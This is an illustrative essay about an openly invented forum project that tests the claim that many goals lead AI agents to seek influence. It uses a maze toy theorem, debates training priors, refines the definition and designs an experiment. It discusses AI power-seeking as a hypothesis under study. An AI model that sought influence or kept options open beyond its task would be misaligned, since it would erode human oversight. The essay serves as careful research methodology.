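Christiano wrote that many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. Suppose a forum wanted to make progress on this claim. The following project and its participants are invented.

The host begins with a toy version. An agent in a maze faces two doors. The left door leads to one prize, and the right door leads to a room from which the agent can reach any one of three others. Going right represents gaining influence, because it keeps more options open. If the agent's ranking of the four prizes is random, its favourite is on the right three times out of four. With *k* prizes on the right, the chance is *k*/(*k* + 1), which approaches 1 as *k* grows. The host lists this as proved.

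One commenter objects that training does not pick goals at random. If developers reward the agent for taking the prize on the left, and training produces the intended goal 95 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise, the agent goes right in only 0.05 × 3/4, or 3.75 per cent, of cases. The host adds a note that the theorem does not show that most trained systems would seek influence. From then on, the participants argue about how often training fails and what goals it produces when it does.

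Another commenter thinks the definition is wrong because it includes an agent that goes right only to get its favourite prize. An agent that valued influence for its own sake would go right even when the prize it had learned to collect was on the left. The group adopts this stricter definition, and the host leaves the old one on the page with the reason for dropping it.

The new definition suggests an experiment in which participants train agents with the rewarded prize always behind the door with more options, so agents that seek the prize score the same as agents that seek options. Participants then move the prize behind the other door and count how many agents still choose the door with more options. Several people build different kinds of maze, and the host keeps one kind secret until the end, much as Chen and colleagues hid a benchmark.

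After two months, the host posts a final summary with the theorem, the objection to applying it, the abandoned definition, and the share of agents that gave up the prize for more options. The host notes that it is still an open question whether large language models have goals in this sense at all. A newcomer who thinks the whole approach is mistaken can read the summary in ten minutes and decide which step to challenge.
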